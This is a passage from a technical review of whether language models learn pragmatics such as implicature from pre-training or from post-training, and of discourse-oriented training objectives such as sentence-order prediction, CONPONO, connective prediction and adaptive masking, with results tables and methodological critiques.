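| Tuned on conversations | BlenderBot | 53% | 53% |
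| One instruction per dataset | T0, Flan-T5 | 56%, 61% | 47%, 62% |
| One instruction per example | GPT-4, ChatGPT, Cohere Command and others | 60–82% | 74–82% |

Without examples, the base models hardly beat chance. The masked models did no worse than GPT-2 XL, which scored 51% and has more than four times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large. Only the models tuned with an instruction for every example did clearly better, and Ruis and colleagues concluded that this kind of tuning is important for pragmatic understanding.

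OpenAI had published little about how it trained its models, so many other differences could explain its models' scores. Cohere's models allow a cleaner comparison, because Command is a tuned version of Cohere's 52-billion-parameter base model. Without examples in the prompt, Command scored 60.2% and the base model 58.5%. With five examples, they scored 75.4% and 65.1%. Tuning therefore added about ten points, but only when the prompt also showed what kind of answer to give.

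Ruis and colleagues did not rule out that pre-training alone might be enough at a larger scale. When given examples, some base models did better when they were larger. By extending this trend in a straight line, they estimated that GPT-3 would match people at 642 billion parameters and Command at 125 billion. These estimates are very rough because each is based on only two model sizes.

### Explaining a speaker's choice of words

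In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) considered a choice between "yes" and "no" too simple a test. They gave models a situation, a remark and two possible replies with roughly the same literal meaning. For example, when asked "Are you going to the gym?", a colleague could admit to slacking off lately or reply, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain the intention behind one reply and why a speaker might prefer it to the other.

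The study tested 22 models, including several families at three stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after direct preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. GPT-4.1 scored each explanation out of ten by comparing it with a reference answer. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more.

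GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different stages of the same model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the later stage won:

| Model | Fine-tuned against base | Preference-tuned against fine-tuned | Preference-tuned against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73 | 80 | 89 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43 | 92 | 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 68 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61 | 90 | 89 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already have noticeable pragmatic competence, that it grows with model size and the amount of training text, and that both kinds of post-training add to it.

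### Problems with the scoring

The researchers had GPT-4o write the replies and the reference explanations. Three of them checked all 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved. The published total is 1,300 because they ask about each item's replies separately. The checks make it unlikely that many reference explanations are plainly wrong, but the explanations still describe the replies the way a post-trained assistant would. A preference-tuned model may score well partly because it writes similarly.

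GPT-4.1's scores agreed fairly well with human raters' scores on a sample of 150 explanations. The rank correlation was 0.85 for base and fine-tuned models but only 0.65 for preference-tuned models, whose scores matter most to the comparison. Even where the scores agree, GPT-4.1 and the human raters may both prefer fuller, more polished explanations.

Two other choices favoured the base models. The researchers excluded incoherent explanations that GPT-4.1 marked as invalid from the averages, instead of counting them as failures. The prompt also opened with an instruction and sample answers from an assistant, although the researchers describe the test as having no examples. This opening did not solve the task, but it showed the base models how to respond to a request.

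A score of 6 is also hard to interpret. Random guessing scores 50% on the yes-or-no test, but nobody has measured what score GPT-4.1 would give a vague, all-purpose explanation. And many of the replies contain no implicature. When a painter asks his brother to move a ladder, one reply is "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now", which the reference describes as direct, enthusiastic agreement. A model can describe this tone without inferring anything unsaid.

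### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the models' age. Yu and colleagues repeated the yes-or-no test, without solved examples, on more recent base models:

| Base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (2022 result) | 57.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 63.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 69.5% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 71.7% |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 70.5% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 75.5% |

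A base model with 7 billion parameters reached about the same accuracy as OpenAI's first tuned GPT-3 models, which scored 72%. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence that pragmatic competence comes from pre-training, because it involves no judge and no reference explanations. Yu and colleagues attribute the base model's accuracy to larger and better training data. OLMo-2 learned from 4 to 6 trillion tokens and Qwen3 from 36 trillion.

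The newer models may have had other advantages. The exchanges have been public since 2020, and the film scripts for longer, so some may have been in their training text. Developers now also often include questions and answers in pre-training data, which would give a base model practice with the format. The newest base models still scored well below the 86% that people reached.

The format of the test also affects the results. As in the tests of connectives, a model's fixed preference for one answer can hide a real effect of context. Ruis and colleagues suspected this kind of problem in Command, whose accuracy rose from 60% to 73% after a single example.

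Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, repeated the experiment with Command R+, a later Cohere model, but scored the answers the model wrote instead of comparing probabilities. Three of the original prompts began "Finish the following text". With these, the model was right only about 1% of the time, because it almost never wrote "yes" or "no". When they added "with yes or no" to the instruction, accuracy rose to about 79%. The result shows that a low score may have little to do with implicature. However, comparing probabilities avoids this particular failure, so the base models' low scores in 2022 need another explanation.

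Some of the exchanges are faulty. For 30 of the 600, at most one of five people agreed with the official answer, and Ruis and colleagues judged 18 of those answers to be wrong. For example, the official meaning of "I'm drowning in work" as a reply to "Are you busy?" is "no". Someone who understood every exchange would therefore score only about 97%. Korde and Resnik also object to exchanges with no implicature, such as "Did he ever fall back on a run?" answered by "All the time, sir."

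### The same models on multiple-choice questions

Flan-T5's results show how much a judgement of a model's pragmatic competence can depend on the test. The version with 11 billion parameters scored 61% on the yes-or-no exchanges, but a smaller version, with 3 billion, was among the best models that Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) tested in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*.

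The test covers seven abilities, including recognising irony, indirect requests and white lies. In one story, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane answers, "The latte is unbelievable here." The model chooses from four explanations: Jane doesn't want to discuss the man, she thinks the coffee is the best in town, the man makes unbelievable lattes, or a coffee break is a bad time to discuss men. Flan-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 beat chance on all seven tasks and sometimes came close to human accuracy. When they were wrong, they usually chose the literal reading.

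The models did worst on jokes, irony and replies that break Grice's maxims, where speakers depart from what listeners expect. Removing the story lowered accuracy most on irony for both people and models, which suggests that the models were using the context. Yet the models stayed reasonably accurate on most tasks when the story's words were shuffled, so they may have relied more on revealing words, such as a mention that someone is angry, than on how the story's events were connected.

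Hu and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply above a billion parameters, but their study cannot separate the effect of size from that of post-training. This is because the only base model they tested was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and every larger model had been instruction-tuned.

In *PUB*, Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the effects of pre-training and later training by comparing base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 14 tasks covering implicature, presupposition and reference. They tested each model with and without three examples, both by having it choose a lettered option and by comparing the probabilities it gave each answer. They then reported the best of the four results. Chat training helped the smaller models considerably, but the large base models did about as well as their chat versions. The large base models could not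 have done so under any of these tests if pre-training had not given them the ability.

But these tasks may measure a fairly shallow ability. Sravanthi and colleagues gave models a hint and asked them to interpret figurative sentences. The models' accuracy fell by 20 points on average when the hint explained why the wrong answer was wrong instead of why the right one was right. People's accuracy differed by only one point. The hints about the right answer shared more words with it, so the models may have been matching words.

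### Teaching an ability or eliciting it

Post-training could raise scores by teaching a model to work out what speakers mean. It could also elicit an ability the model already had, for instance by getting it to answer a question instead of adding more questions. If post-training mainly elicits the ability, a base model should get similar scores with a suitable prompt, even if the prompt contains no information about implicatures.

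PaLM, a large base model from Google, fits this prediction. On a reduced set of the same exchanges, it scored 64.4% without examples and 91.7% with two. Two solved examples can hardly teach a model what hundreds of unrelated replies imply. The reduced set is easier because its creators removed exchanges that they found ambiguous. According to Ruis and colleagues, people scored 92.8% on the exchanges that the two tests share and 71.9% on those found only in the longer test. Even so, PaLM improved much more than the other base models did.

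Ruis and colleagues also gave two models examples in which "yes" and "no" were assigned at random. Accuracy did not fall, so the examples must have helped by showing the format of the answer. However, both models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that examples work the same way for base models.

Cohere's two models are harder to reconcile with the view that instruction tuning only elicits what a model learned in pre-training. They shared their pre-training and were given the same five examples, but the tuned model still scored ten points higher. It may have learned something about implicature from tuning, or thousands of instructions may elicit more than five examples do.

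In GPT-4.1's comparisons, supervised fine-tuning helped less in the largest model of each family, and OLMo-2-32B's base version beat its fine-tuned version. This fits elicitation, since a stronger base model would need less help. By contrast, the preference-tuned versions of both large models won about nine in ten comparisons against the fine-tuned versions. Either preference tuning adds something that supervised fine-tuning does not, or GPT-4.1 favors the style that preference tuning produces.

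Evidence from models' internal states also favours the view that later training elicits pragmatic competence already acquired in pre-training. Kwon's probes detected what the sender of a message wanted from the internal states of two base models, although the senders had stated it almost explicitly.

Korde and Resnik propose a test that would suit base models better, because it needs no instructions. It relies on Grice's observation that a speaker can cancel an implicature. If someone answers a dinner invitation with "I have an exam tomorrow", they can naturally add "but I'd love to come", which would contradict a plain "no". A model that recognises the difference should give the addition a higher probability after the remark about the exam. However, a model that missed the implied refusal would also pass, so researchers would need to check that the model expects the speaker to decline. Researchers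 can get the probabilities from base models with public weights, but not from the leading commercial models.

### Training on a model's own explanations

Another way to approach the question is to train a model without giving it any outside information about pragmatics. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, did this with Qwen3 models that had already had post-training. The method works as follows:

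1. The model invents short situations, each with a question about what someone means and a target answer.
2. It judges its own questions, and the program discards the half in which it has least confidence.
3. It answers the remaining questions with a prompt that tells it to compare what the speaker said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else.
4. It judges its answers against the targets. The program keeps the reasoning that led to good answers and trains the model on it, with the special prompt removed.
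5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers more of its own questions and receives a reward when it judges the answer to be right.

For the party invitation, the third step might be to reason that if Juan had wanted to come, he would have said yes and had no reason to mention work, so he is probably declining.

Across three tests, accuracy rose by an average of 5.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 5.5 points for the 14-billion one. The larger model's accuracy rose from 82.7% to 86.5% on the yes-or-no exchanges, which is about the human average. On Hu and colleagues' questions it rose from 81.7% to 85.8%, although the margin of error is nearly three points either way.

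Nobody labelled the training data and no stronger model supplied answers, so whatever the model needed for these gains must already have been present in some form. This is good evidence that the last few points of performance came from eliciting an existing ability. It doesn't show where the ability first came from, because the models had already been trained on instructions. Researchers would have to start from a base model to find that out.

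Comparing alternative remarks may not be the main cause of the improvement. Park and colleagues also trained models with a general instruction to reason about pragmatics, and the 14-billion-parameter version of this control reached 84.3% on the exchanges and 84.6% on the multiple-choice questions. Much of the improvement therefore came from more general practice. The model's judgements are also imperfect, and agreed with human reviewers 80% of the time on a set of 100 answers.

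Other work trains models on explanations from an external source. *Understand the Implication* (2025) reports that small models learn more from worked reasoning about implicatures than from correct answers alone, and that the benefit carries over to presupposition and reference. This transfer makes it less likely that the models only picked up patterns in one set of questions, but the training could have either taught them a new ability or elicited one they already had. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) puts theories of pragmatics into the prompt without changing the model.

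### Results for models from 2026

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight post-trained models in English and Chinese. The English part uses the questions from Hu and colleagues, the yes-or-no exchanges and 60 new questions about longer dialogues from a television comedy, with the characters' names replaced. Ten native speakers answered the new questions. The table shows the English results for five of the models:

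| | Written for tests (average of seven tasks) | Dialogue: humour | Dialogue: irony | Dialogue: maxims | Yes-or-no exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 78% | 95% | 87% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88% | 62% | 85% | 65% | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78% | 27% | 48% | 47% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 28% | 47% | 43% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57% | 18% | 35% | 45% | 63% |
| People | – | 66% | 85% | 79% | – |

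Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than the native speakers on all three dialogue tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes models as well below human performance overall, citing Sravanthi and colleagues' results from 2024. That is no longer true of the best models on questions like these. However, ten people is a small sample, and the model may have seen the scripts in training, in which case changing the names would not have disguised the plot.

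Every model did worse on the longer dialogues. Gemini's score on humour, irony and maxims combined fell from 99% on the questions written for tests to 87% on the dialogues, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 68% to 41%. The models' mistakes were more literal than people's. On the English irony questions, for instance, 54% of the models' wrong answers were literal readings of the remark, compared with 45% of people's. Asking the models to consider the speaker's thoughts before answering reduced the share of literal mistakes, but they often chose a different wrong answer instead.

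The low scores on the yes-or-no exchanges are another reason to be cautious about format. Llama-3.3-70B scored 65% here, but 84% when Korde and Resnik tested it on largely the same exchanges with other prompts. This 19-point difference is larger than the ten-point gap between Cohere's base and tuned models. Llama, a post-trained model, also scored lower here than the base version of OLMo-2-32B did in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

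Models can also answer inconsistently when the details of a conversation change. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) made small edits to conversations, such as changing "didn't" to "did". GPT-3.5 gave correct answers about 71% of the originals and 71% of the edited versions, but it was right about a conversation and all its edited versions only 43% of the time.

The Chinese results give some indirect evidence about pre-training. The four models from American developers averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while the four from Chinese developers averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese. Cao and colleagues suggest that the mixture of languages in the pre-training text may be responsible. But the developers' post-training data probably differ in the same way, and the study included no base models, which could have shown whether the difference came from pre-training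 or post-training.

### What the results imply for masking

Nearly all of these models learned to predict words from left to right, so the results bear mainly on the claim that word prediction of any kind is too weak to teach pragmatics. The newer base models are evidence against a strong version of that claim. The OLMo-2 base models exceed chance by more than 20 points on a test where GPT-3 exceeded it by less than 8. They did so with fewer parameters and more training text, as one would expect if word prediction provided a weak but usable signal.

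The success of post-training is not necessarily evidence against word prediction either. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same left-to-right loss as pre-training, applied to instructions and answers, so when it helps, the improvement comes from the different text and not from a different kind of prediction. Preference tuning does change the objective, because it trains the model on which of two answers people or other models prefer.

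There is little evidence about masking itself. BERT and RoBERTa scored about 55% on the yes-or-no exchanges, but so did left-to-right models several times their size. Flan-T5 began as T5, which learned by restoring damaged text. After instruction tuning it did well on Hu and colleagues' questions, so this kind of pre-training did not stop it from acquiring pragmatic ability later. In Sravanthi and colleagues' tests, the untuned T5 with 11 billion parameters scored far below its tuned version, whereas Llama 2's large base models nearly matched their tuned versions. Restoring damaged text may teach less pragmatics than left-to-right prediction, or it may only give a model less practice at answering questions.

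Masked diffusion models would provide a better test, since developers have trained them with billions of parameters and can also tune them on instructions with a masked loss. The yes-or-no exchanges would suit them well because the word to predict comes last, so a masked model and a left-to-right model would predict "yes" or "no" from the same text.

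## Training objectives aimed at discourse

If predicting masked words gives a model too little practice in relating sentences, developers can add an objective that trains this skill directly, or choose more carefully which words to mask. Researchers have tried both, mostly between 2017 and 2020 and with models that are small by today's standards. Many of the new models beat older ones, but it is more useful to compare them with a masked model of the same size and similar training.

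### Next-sentence prediction

BERT's second objective was next-sentence prediction. Each input contained two stretches of text, usually several sentences long. Half the time the second stretch followed the first in the original text, and half the time it came from a random place in the training text. BERT predicted which was the case from its state at a special token at the start of the input. Devlin and colleagues added this task because question answering and inference depend on how two sentences are related, which word prediction does not capture directly.

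In next sentence prediction, BERT learned to tell whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text, and it was correct 97% to 98% of the time. The task is easy because a randomly chosen second passage is usually about a different topic. If the first passage describes a volcano and the second a tax law, a model can reject the pair without checking whether one leads to the other.

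In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation on a small version of their model. After training on next-sentence prediction, it recognised genuine pairs 90.5% of the time. But when tested on whether two consecutive stretches of text were in the right order, it scored 52.0%, about the same as guessing. They concluded that the model had learned only to detect a change of topic, which masking already teaches to some extent.

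Researchers disagree about whether the objective helped. When Devlin and colleagues left it out, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9% on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and by about half a point on MNLI and SQuAD. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) found no such loss. Liu, Ott and colleagues trained models the size of the smaller BERT on BERT's original text, arranging the input in four ways. RACE, in the last column, consists of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China.

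| Input | Next-sentence prediction | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stretches of several sentences | Yes | 78.7 | 84.0 | 64.2 |
| Two single sentences | Yes | 76.2 | 82.9 | 63.0 |
| Continuous text, sometimes crossing into another document | No | 79.1 | 84.7 | 64.8 |
| Continuous text from one document | No | 79.7 | 84.7 | 65.6 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the BERT team may have removed next-sentence prediction but kept the paired inputs. Half of the inputs would then still have joined two unrelated passages, leaving less useful context for predicting each hidden word, with no benefit from the pairing. The RoBERTa comparison doesn't isolate the objective either, because the versions without it were also trained on longer continuous passages. It does show that replacing next-sentence prediction with training on continuous text doesn't lower scores on these tests.

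### Sentence-order prediction

For ALBERT, Lan and colleagues kept the pairs of consecutive passages but replaced the random pairs with consecutive passages in swapped order. The order was swapped half the time, and the model had to predict whether it was right. Both passages have the same topic in either order, so the model needs other clues. In "Jane bought a bicycle. She rode it to work", for example, the pronouns show which sentence comes second.

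They compared three versions of a 12-million-parameter ALBERT, all trained with masking. The first three rows show accuracy on the training tasks themselves:

| Test | Masking only | With next-sentence prediction | With sentence-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring hidden words | 54.9 | 54.5 | 54.0 |
| Genuine or random pair | 52.4 | 90.5 | 78.9 |
| Right or swapped order | 53.3 | 52.0 | 86.5 |
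| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 78.1 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| MNLI | 81.5 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| RACE | 61.7 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Average of five language tasks | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

The model trained to predict sentence order could also identify most random pairs of text segments, although it had never trained on them. It scored about one point higher on average than a model trained with masking alone, with the largest gains on SQuAD 2.0 and RACE, where a model reads a whole passage. It was slightly less accurate at predicting masked words.

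This is the clearest evidence that a sentence-level objective adds something to masking, but it comes from a very small model. A model can also learn which sentence comes first without learning how the two are related. The pronouns in the bicycle example show the order but not whether the second sentence gives a result, a reason or just the next event. This may be why most versions of ALBERT failed Pandia and colleagues' connective tests despite its extra objective.

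### Predicting text at a distance

Iter and colleagues combined random and same-topic alternatives in an objective they called CONPONO. It works as follows:

1. The program picks four consecutive sentences as an anchor.
2. It picks a target of three sentences from the same paragraph, at a distance $k$ before or after the anchor. At a distance of 1 the two are adjacent, and at greater distances the program leaves out the sentences between them.
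3. It mixes the target with 31 wrong candidates, three from the same document and 28 from other documents.
4. The model scores how well each candidate fits at that distance, and training raises the score of the right one relative to the others.

Write $s_i$ for the anchor, $s_j$ for a candidate and $g$ for the network. The network reads the anchor alone to produce a list of numbers $c_i = g(s_i)$, and reads the anchor and candidate together to produce $t_j = g(s_i, s_j)$. The score and the loss are

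$$f_k(s_j, s_i) = \exp(t_j^{\top} W_k c_i)$$

$$L_k = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f_k(s_{i+k}, s_i)}{\sum_{s_j \in S} f_k(s_j, s_i)}\right]$$

where $W_k$ is a table of learned weights for distance $k$, and $S$ is the set of 32 candidates. This is a contrastive loss, because only the right candidate's score relative to the others matters.

A model that guesses gives each candidate a probability of 1/32, for a loss of 3.47. A model that uses topic to rule out the 28 candidates from other documents, but can't choose among the remaining four, has a loss of 1.39. Topic therefore accounts for much of the possible improvement, but the model has to learn about order and distance to reduce the loss further.

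Iter and colleagues started from the smaller BERT and continued training it with both this objective and masking. They tested the resulting model on DiscoEval, seven groups of probing tasks from Chen, Chu and Gimpel's *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations* (2019). The tasks are designed to test what a model's states encode about a sentence's role in a text. In one item, a sentence about Bonnie's excitement at having lost weight has been moved to the front of a five-sentence story, and the classifier must identify its correct position, after she tries on some jeans that are too big.

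The table includes a BERT that Iter and colleagues trained further on sentence order, using the same number of examples as CONPONO:

| DiscoEval task | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base with sentence order | CONPONO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position of a moved sentence | 53.1 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 60.7 |
| Order of two sentences | 68.5 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Whether one of six sentences is an intruder | 58.9 | 59.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
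| Whether a sentence is from a paper's abstract | 80.3 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Relation whose connective was removed | 41.9 | 44.3 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| Relation that never had a connective | 42.4 | 43.6 | 40.5 | 44.9 |
| Relation in a discourse tree | 58.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Average | 57.7 | 58.6 | 60.6 | 63.0 |

CONPONO beat BERT-large with a third of the parameters. Its biggest gains over BERT-base were in detecting sentences that don't belong and putting sentences in order, two tasks that closely resemble its training. It improved much less at classifying discourse relations, and Iter and colleagues themselves note that the method helps most with ordering.

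The comparison with plain BERT also overstates CONPONO's advantage. The BERT scores come from Chen and colleagues, who encoded sentences separately for the ordering tasks. Iter and colleagues encoded them in pairs, which let the model compare them directly through attention. The BERT model with sentence-order training is a fairer baseline, and CONPONO beats it by 2.4 points on average. RoBERTa's low DiscoEval average of 51.4 may have a similar cause. If Iter and colleagues read its summary token, as they did for their own model, they used a state that no sentence-level objective had trained. Koto and colleagues averaged the states of all the words instead, and RoBERTa ranked near the top.

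When the targets were always adjacent to the anchor, the DiscoEval average fell from 63.1 to 59.3. Allowing distances beyond two brought no further gain. Removing masked-word prediction lowered the average to 60.8, so the sentence-level objective supplemented word prediction but did not replace it.

Iter and colleagues also tested three tasks that are not specifically about discourse. They summarise the gains over BERT-base as 2% to 6%, although their detailed results show seven points on COPA:

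| Task | BERT-base | BERT-base with sentence order | CONPONO | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one text entails another (RTE) | 66.4 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 62.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Finding a missing name in a news article (ReCoRD) | 61.2 | – | 63.2 | 69.8 |

On RTE, the simpler order task helped slightly more than CONPONO. On ReCoRD, BERT-large did much better than CONPONO, even though it had to pick out the name itself, which is harder than choosing among completed sentences. Iter and colleagues infer that a larger model can make up for lacking the objective on this task. They did not report results for a BERT-base given the same extra training with masking alone, so some of the gains may come from the extra training.

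### Connectives as free labels

Connectives such as "because" and "but" indicate which relation holds between two sentences, information that objectives based on sentence order don't provide. Writers already use them in ordinary text, so they can serve as training labels without manual annotation. In *DisSent*, Nie, Bennett and Goodman (2017) used a grammatical parser to collect 4.7 million pairs of clauses or sentences from novels, each joined by one of 15 connectives. They removed the connective and trained a network to predict it. "She's late to class" and "she missed the bus" probably go with "because", while "She's good at soccer" and "she missed the goal" go with "but".

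Once trained, BERT chose the original connective 77.5% of the time. A classifier that used only words and short phrases, without a representation of either sentence's meaning, scored 51.8%. The difference suggests that BERT had learned more than the obvious clues in individual words and phrases.

Less of this carried over to relations without a connective. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to name such relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank, with and without first training it to predict connectives. Plain BERT scored 52.7%. Training first on five, eight or all 15 connectives gave 54.7%, 52.4% and 53.2% respectively, and training first on the human-labelled MNLI dataset gave 53.7%. The largest improvement amounts to about 24 of the 1,188 test items.

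Sileo, Van De Cruys and colleagues (2019) used a wider range of labels in *Mining Discourse Markers for Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning*. They searched web text for sentences that began with a single adverb or conjunction followed by a comma, and collected 174 markers, including "sadly" and "coincidentally". They then trained an LSTM to predict the missing marker.

Their most informative experiment tested whether the network needed the relation between the two sentences. They replaced the second sentence of each pair with one from another pair that had the same marker. For example, if "however" had joined "It rained all day" and "We went swimming", the second sentence might become "The soup was cold". The network can still learn what kind of sentence tends to follow "however", but not what makes the two sentences contrast.

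This lowered average performance on nine general tests, such as judging whether a review is positive, only from 86.2 to 85.9. Even on unmarked discourse relations, accuracy fell only from 52.5% to 51.0% with five broad categories and from 40.0% to 39.5% with finer ones. The network had evidently gained most of its benefit from the separate sentences.

Sileo and colleagues also removed the examples that were easy for a simple word-based classifier, such as "thirdly" after a sentence containing "secondly". Pandia and colleagues proposed a similar remedy, which was to make shallow clues less reliable. Removing the easy examples slightly lowered the scores of Sileo and colleagues' network on general tests and on unmarked relations. That network was not a Transformer and had no masked pre-training, so a stronger model might make better use of the difficult examples.

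### Why marked relations are different

Connective prediction also assumes that a relation stays the same when the connective is removed. Researchers had known since 2008 that classifiers trained on examples with the connective removed did poorly on relations that writers had expressed without one. Liu, Wan and Strube investigated the cause in *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?* (2024).

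Two trained students relabelled the relations in 100 examples from the Penn Discourse Treebank after the connectives had been removed. In 37 cases the new label differed from the original. In one example, a bank's stock plummeted and "then" management recommended suspending dividend payments. Without "then", the suspension looks like the reason for the fall rather than a later event. Other examples became ambiguous or no longer expressed any clear relation.

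Some of the 37 differences may be ordinary disagreement, because the students' agreement with each other was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a classifier showed the same pattern across the whole collection. Its answer changed for about 30% of the marked examples when the researchers put the connective back, and for only about 5% of the unmarked examples when they inserted the connective that annotators had suggested.

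This makes sense if writers tend to use a connective where readers would otherwise miss the relation. The label then contains information that the two sentences lack, so a model that must predict it without the connective learns from misleading examples. Ordinary masking has the same difficulty, since it can hide only the connectives that writers chose to include.

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding examples in which the connective strongly changed the model's representation, and by training the classifier to predict both the missing connective and the relation. Both steps improved the recognition of unmarked relations, but they require data with labelled relations, which is harder to obtain than raw text.

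### Choosing which words to hide

A developer can also keep the masked objective but change which words it hides. ALBERT's training hides one, two or three whole words in a row, with probabilities of about 55%, 27% and 18%. If only "House" is hidden in "White House correspondents", the model can guess it from the neighbouring words, whereas hiding the whole phrase forces the model to use words further away. But three words rarely make up a whole clause, so much of the sentence usually remains visible.

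Skip-thought, which predates BERT, was trained to predict whole neighbouring sentences from a single one. Nie and colleagues report that, on almost all the tests they compared, their LSTM learned more useful sentence representations by predicting only connectives than Skip-thought did by predicting every word of the next sentence. This fits the weak-signal argument, since most of those words depend little on how the sentences are related.

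Hiding connectives more often would strengthen the signal within masked training. In the earlier invented example, if 60% of connectives were hidden instead of 15%, with fewer other words hidden to compensate, pragmatic reasoning would reduce the average loss by 0.032 nats instead of 0.008. Many connectives would still be predictable from shallow clues, and unmarked relations would still have no connective to hide.

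Edman and Fraser let the model's own mistakes decide what to hide. In *Mask and You Shall Receive*, they give every token in the vocabulary its own masking weight and update it after every 200 batches of training text:

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.2\,w_{\text{old}} + 0.8\,p\,(1 - a)$$

Here $p$ is the overall share of tokens to hide and $a$ is the model's recent accuracy on that token, slightly smoothed. With $p$ at 0.15, a token the model restores 90% of the time drops from a weight of 0.15 to about 0.04 after one update, while one it restores 20% of the time drops only to about 0.13. The program then rescales the weights to keep the average share the same, so it hides the difficult token about three times as often as the easy one.

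The method came to mask adverbs, verbs, numbers and subordinating conjunctions such as "because" and "although" more often. Edman and Fraser suggest that the model may have trouble with the logical connections between clauses. But a word can also be hard to predict because several others would fit equally well, and masking it more often won't change that.

They trained models on 10 million words, averaged the results of three runs, and compared adaptive masking with ordinary masking. In both cases below, the hidden share fell from 40% to 15% during training:

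| Test | Ordinary masking | Adaptive masking |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50.2 | 50.9 |
| Entity tracking | 44.5 | 44.4 |
| MNLI, after fine-tuning | 61.8 | 62.3 |
| RTE, after fine-tuning | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| Average of seven fine-tuned tasks | 69.4 | 70.1 |

The gains are small, and the two tests closest to discourse hardly changed. With a constant share of masked tokens, the average for fine-tuned tasks rose more, from 68.5 to 70.0, but EWoK fell slightly. Edman and Fraser also tried a version based on the size of the loss instead of accuracy. This version concentrated masking on names and word fragments and generally did worse, so the results depend on how a difficult word is defined.

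*SemMask* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied selective masking to much larger models, fine-tuning the masked diffusion models LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). When such models fill in text starting with their most confident guesses, they tend to begin with words near the start of the text and function words such as articles and prepositions, which can leave them without an overall plan.

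SemMask measures how strongly the model's loss responds to each token, which mostly singles out nouns and verbs. As more of the text is masked during training, it keeps these tokens visible for longer, and it gives them extra weight in the loss when they are masked. The model thus learns to predict the main content first and then the function words around it. Connectives are mostly function words, so the model might choose between "so" and "but" only after it has predicted the content of both clauses, but the experiments did not examine connectives.

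Chen and colleagues tested SemMask on story writing, writing sentences from keywords, and programming. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, SemMask raised LLaDA's accuracy on a set of programming problems from 45% to 64% and Dream's from 63% to 71%, with fewer generation steps. For stories, the average rating given by GPT-5.1 rose from 2.77 to 3.01 for LLaDA and from 3.02 to 3.13 for Dream. Chen and colleagues describe the texts as more coherent, based on these ratings and on similarity to reference texts. Better planning could produce such results without the models getting any better at understanding what a speaker implies.

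### Coherence, pragmatics and larger models

All these methods most clearly improved how well models put sentences in order and notice ones that don't belong. Naming the relation between two sentences improved less, and none of the experiments tested implicature. DiscoEval doesn't test it either, because its tasks concern the order, topic and relations of sentences. *Disco-Bench* (2023) adds that DiscoEval covers only English and only models that encode sentences, so it doesn't measure how well a model writes connected text.

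There is reason to expect little transfer to pragmatics, because none of these objectives supplies a label for implicatures. Their labels come from order, distance and connectives, which are visible in the text, as implicatures are not. A model can tell that "There is a garage round the corner" follows the motorist's remark about petrol without inferring that the speaker thinks the garage is open. The order would be equally clear if the speaker knew the garage was shut and was being unhelpful.

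The effect of scale is harder to judge, because the controlled comparisons of sentence-level objectives used models of at most about 110 million parameters. Comparisons between finished models suggest that size, text and training time matter more than the objective. On the RACE exam questions, BERT-large scored 72.0%, while RoBERTa-large, which was trained without next-sentence prediction and for longer on more text, scored 83.2%. The largest ALBERT, trained with sentence-order prediction, scored 86.5%, but its architecture also differed from RoBERTa's, so these scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the objective.

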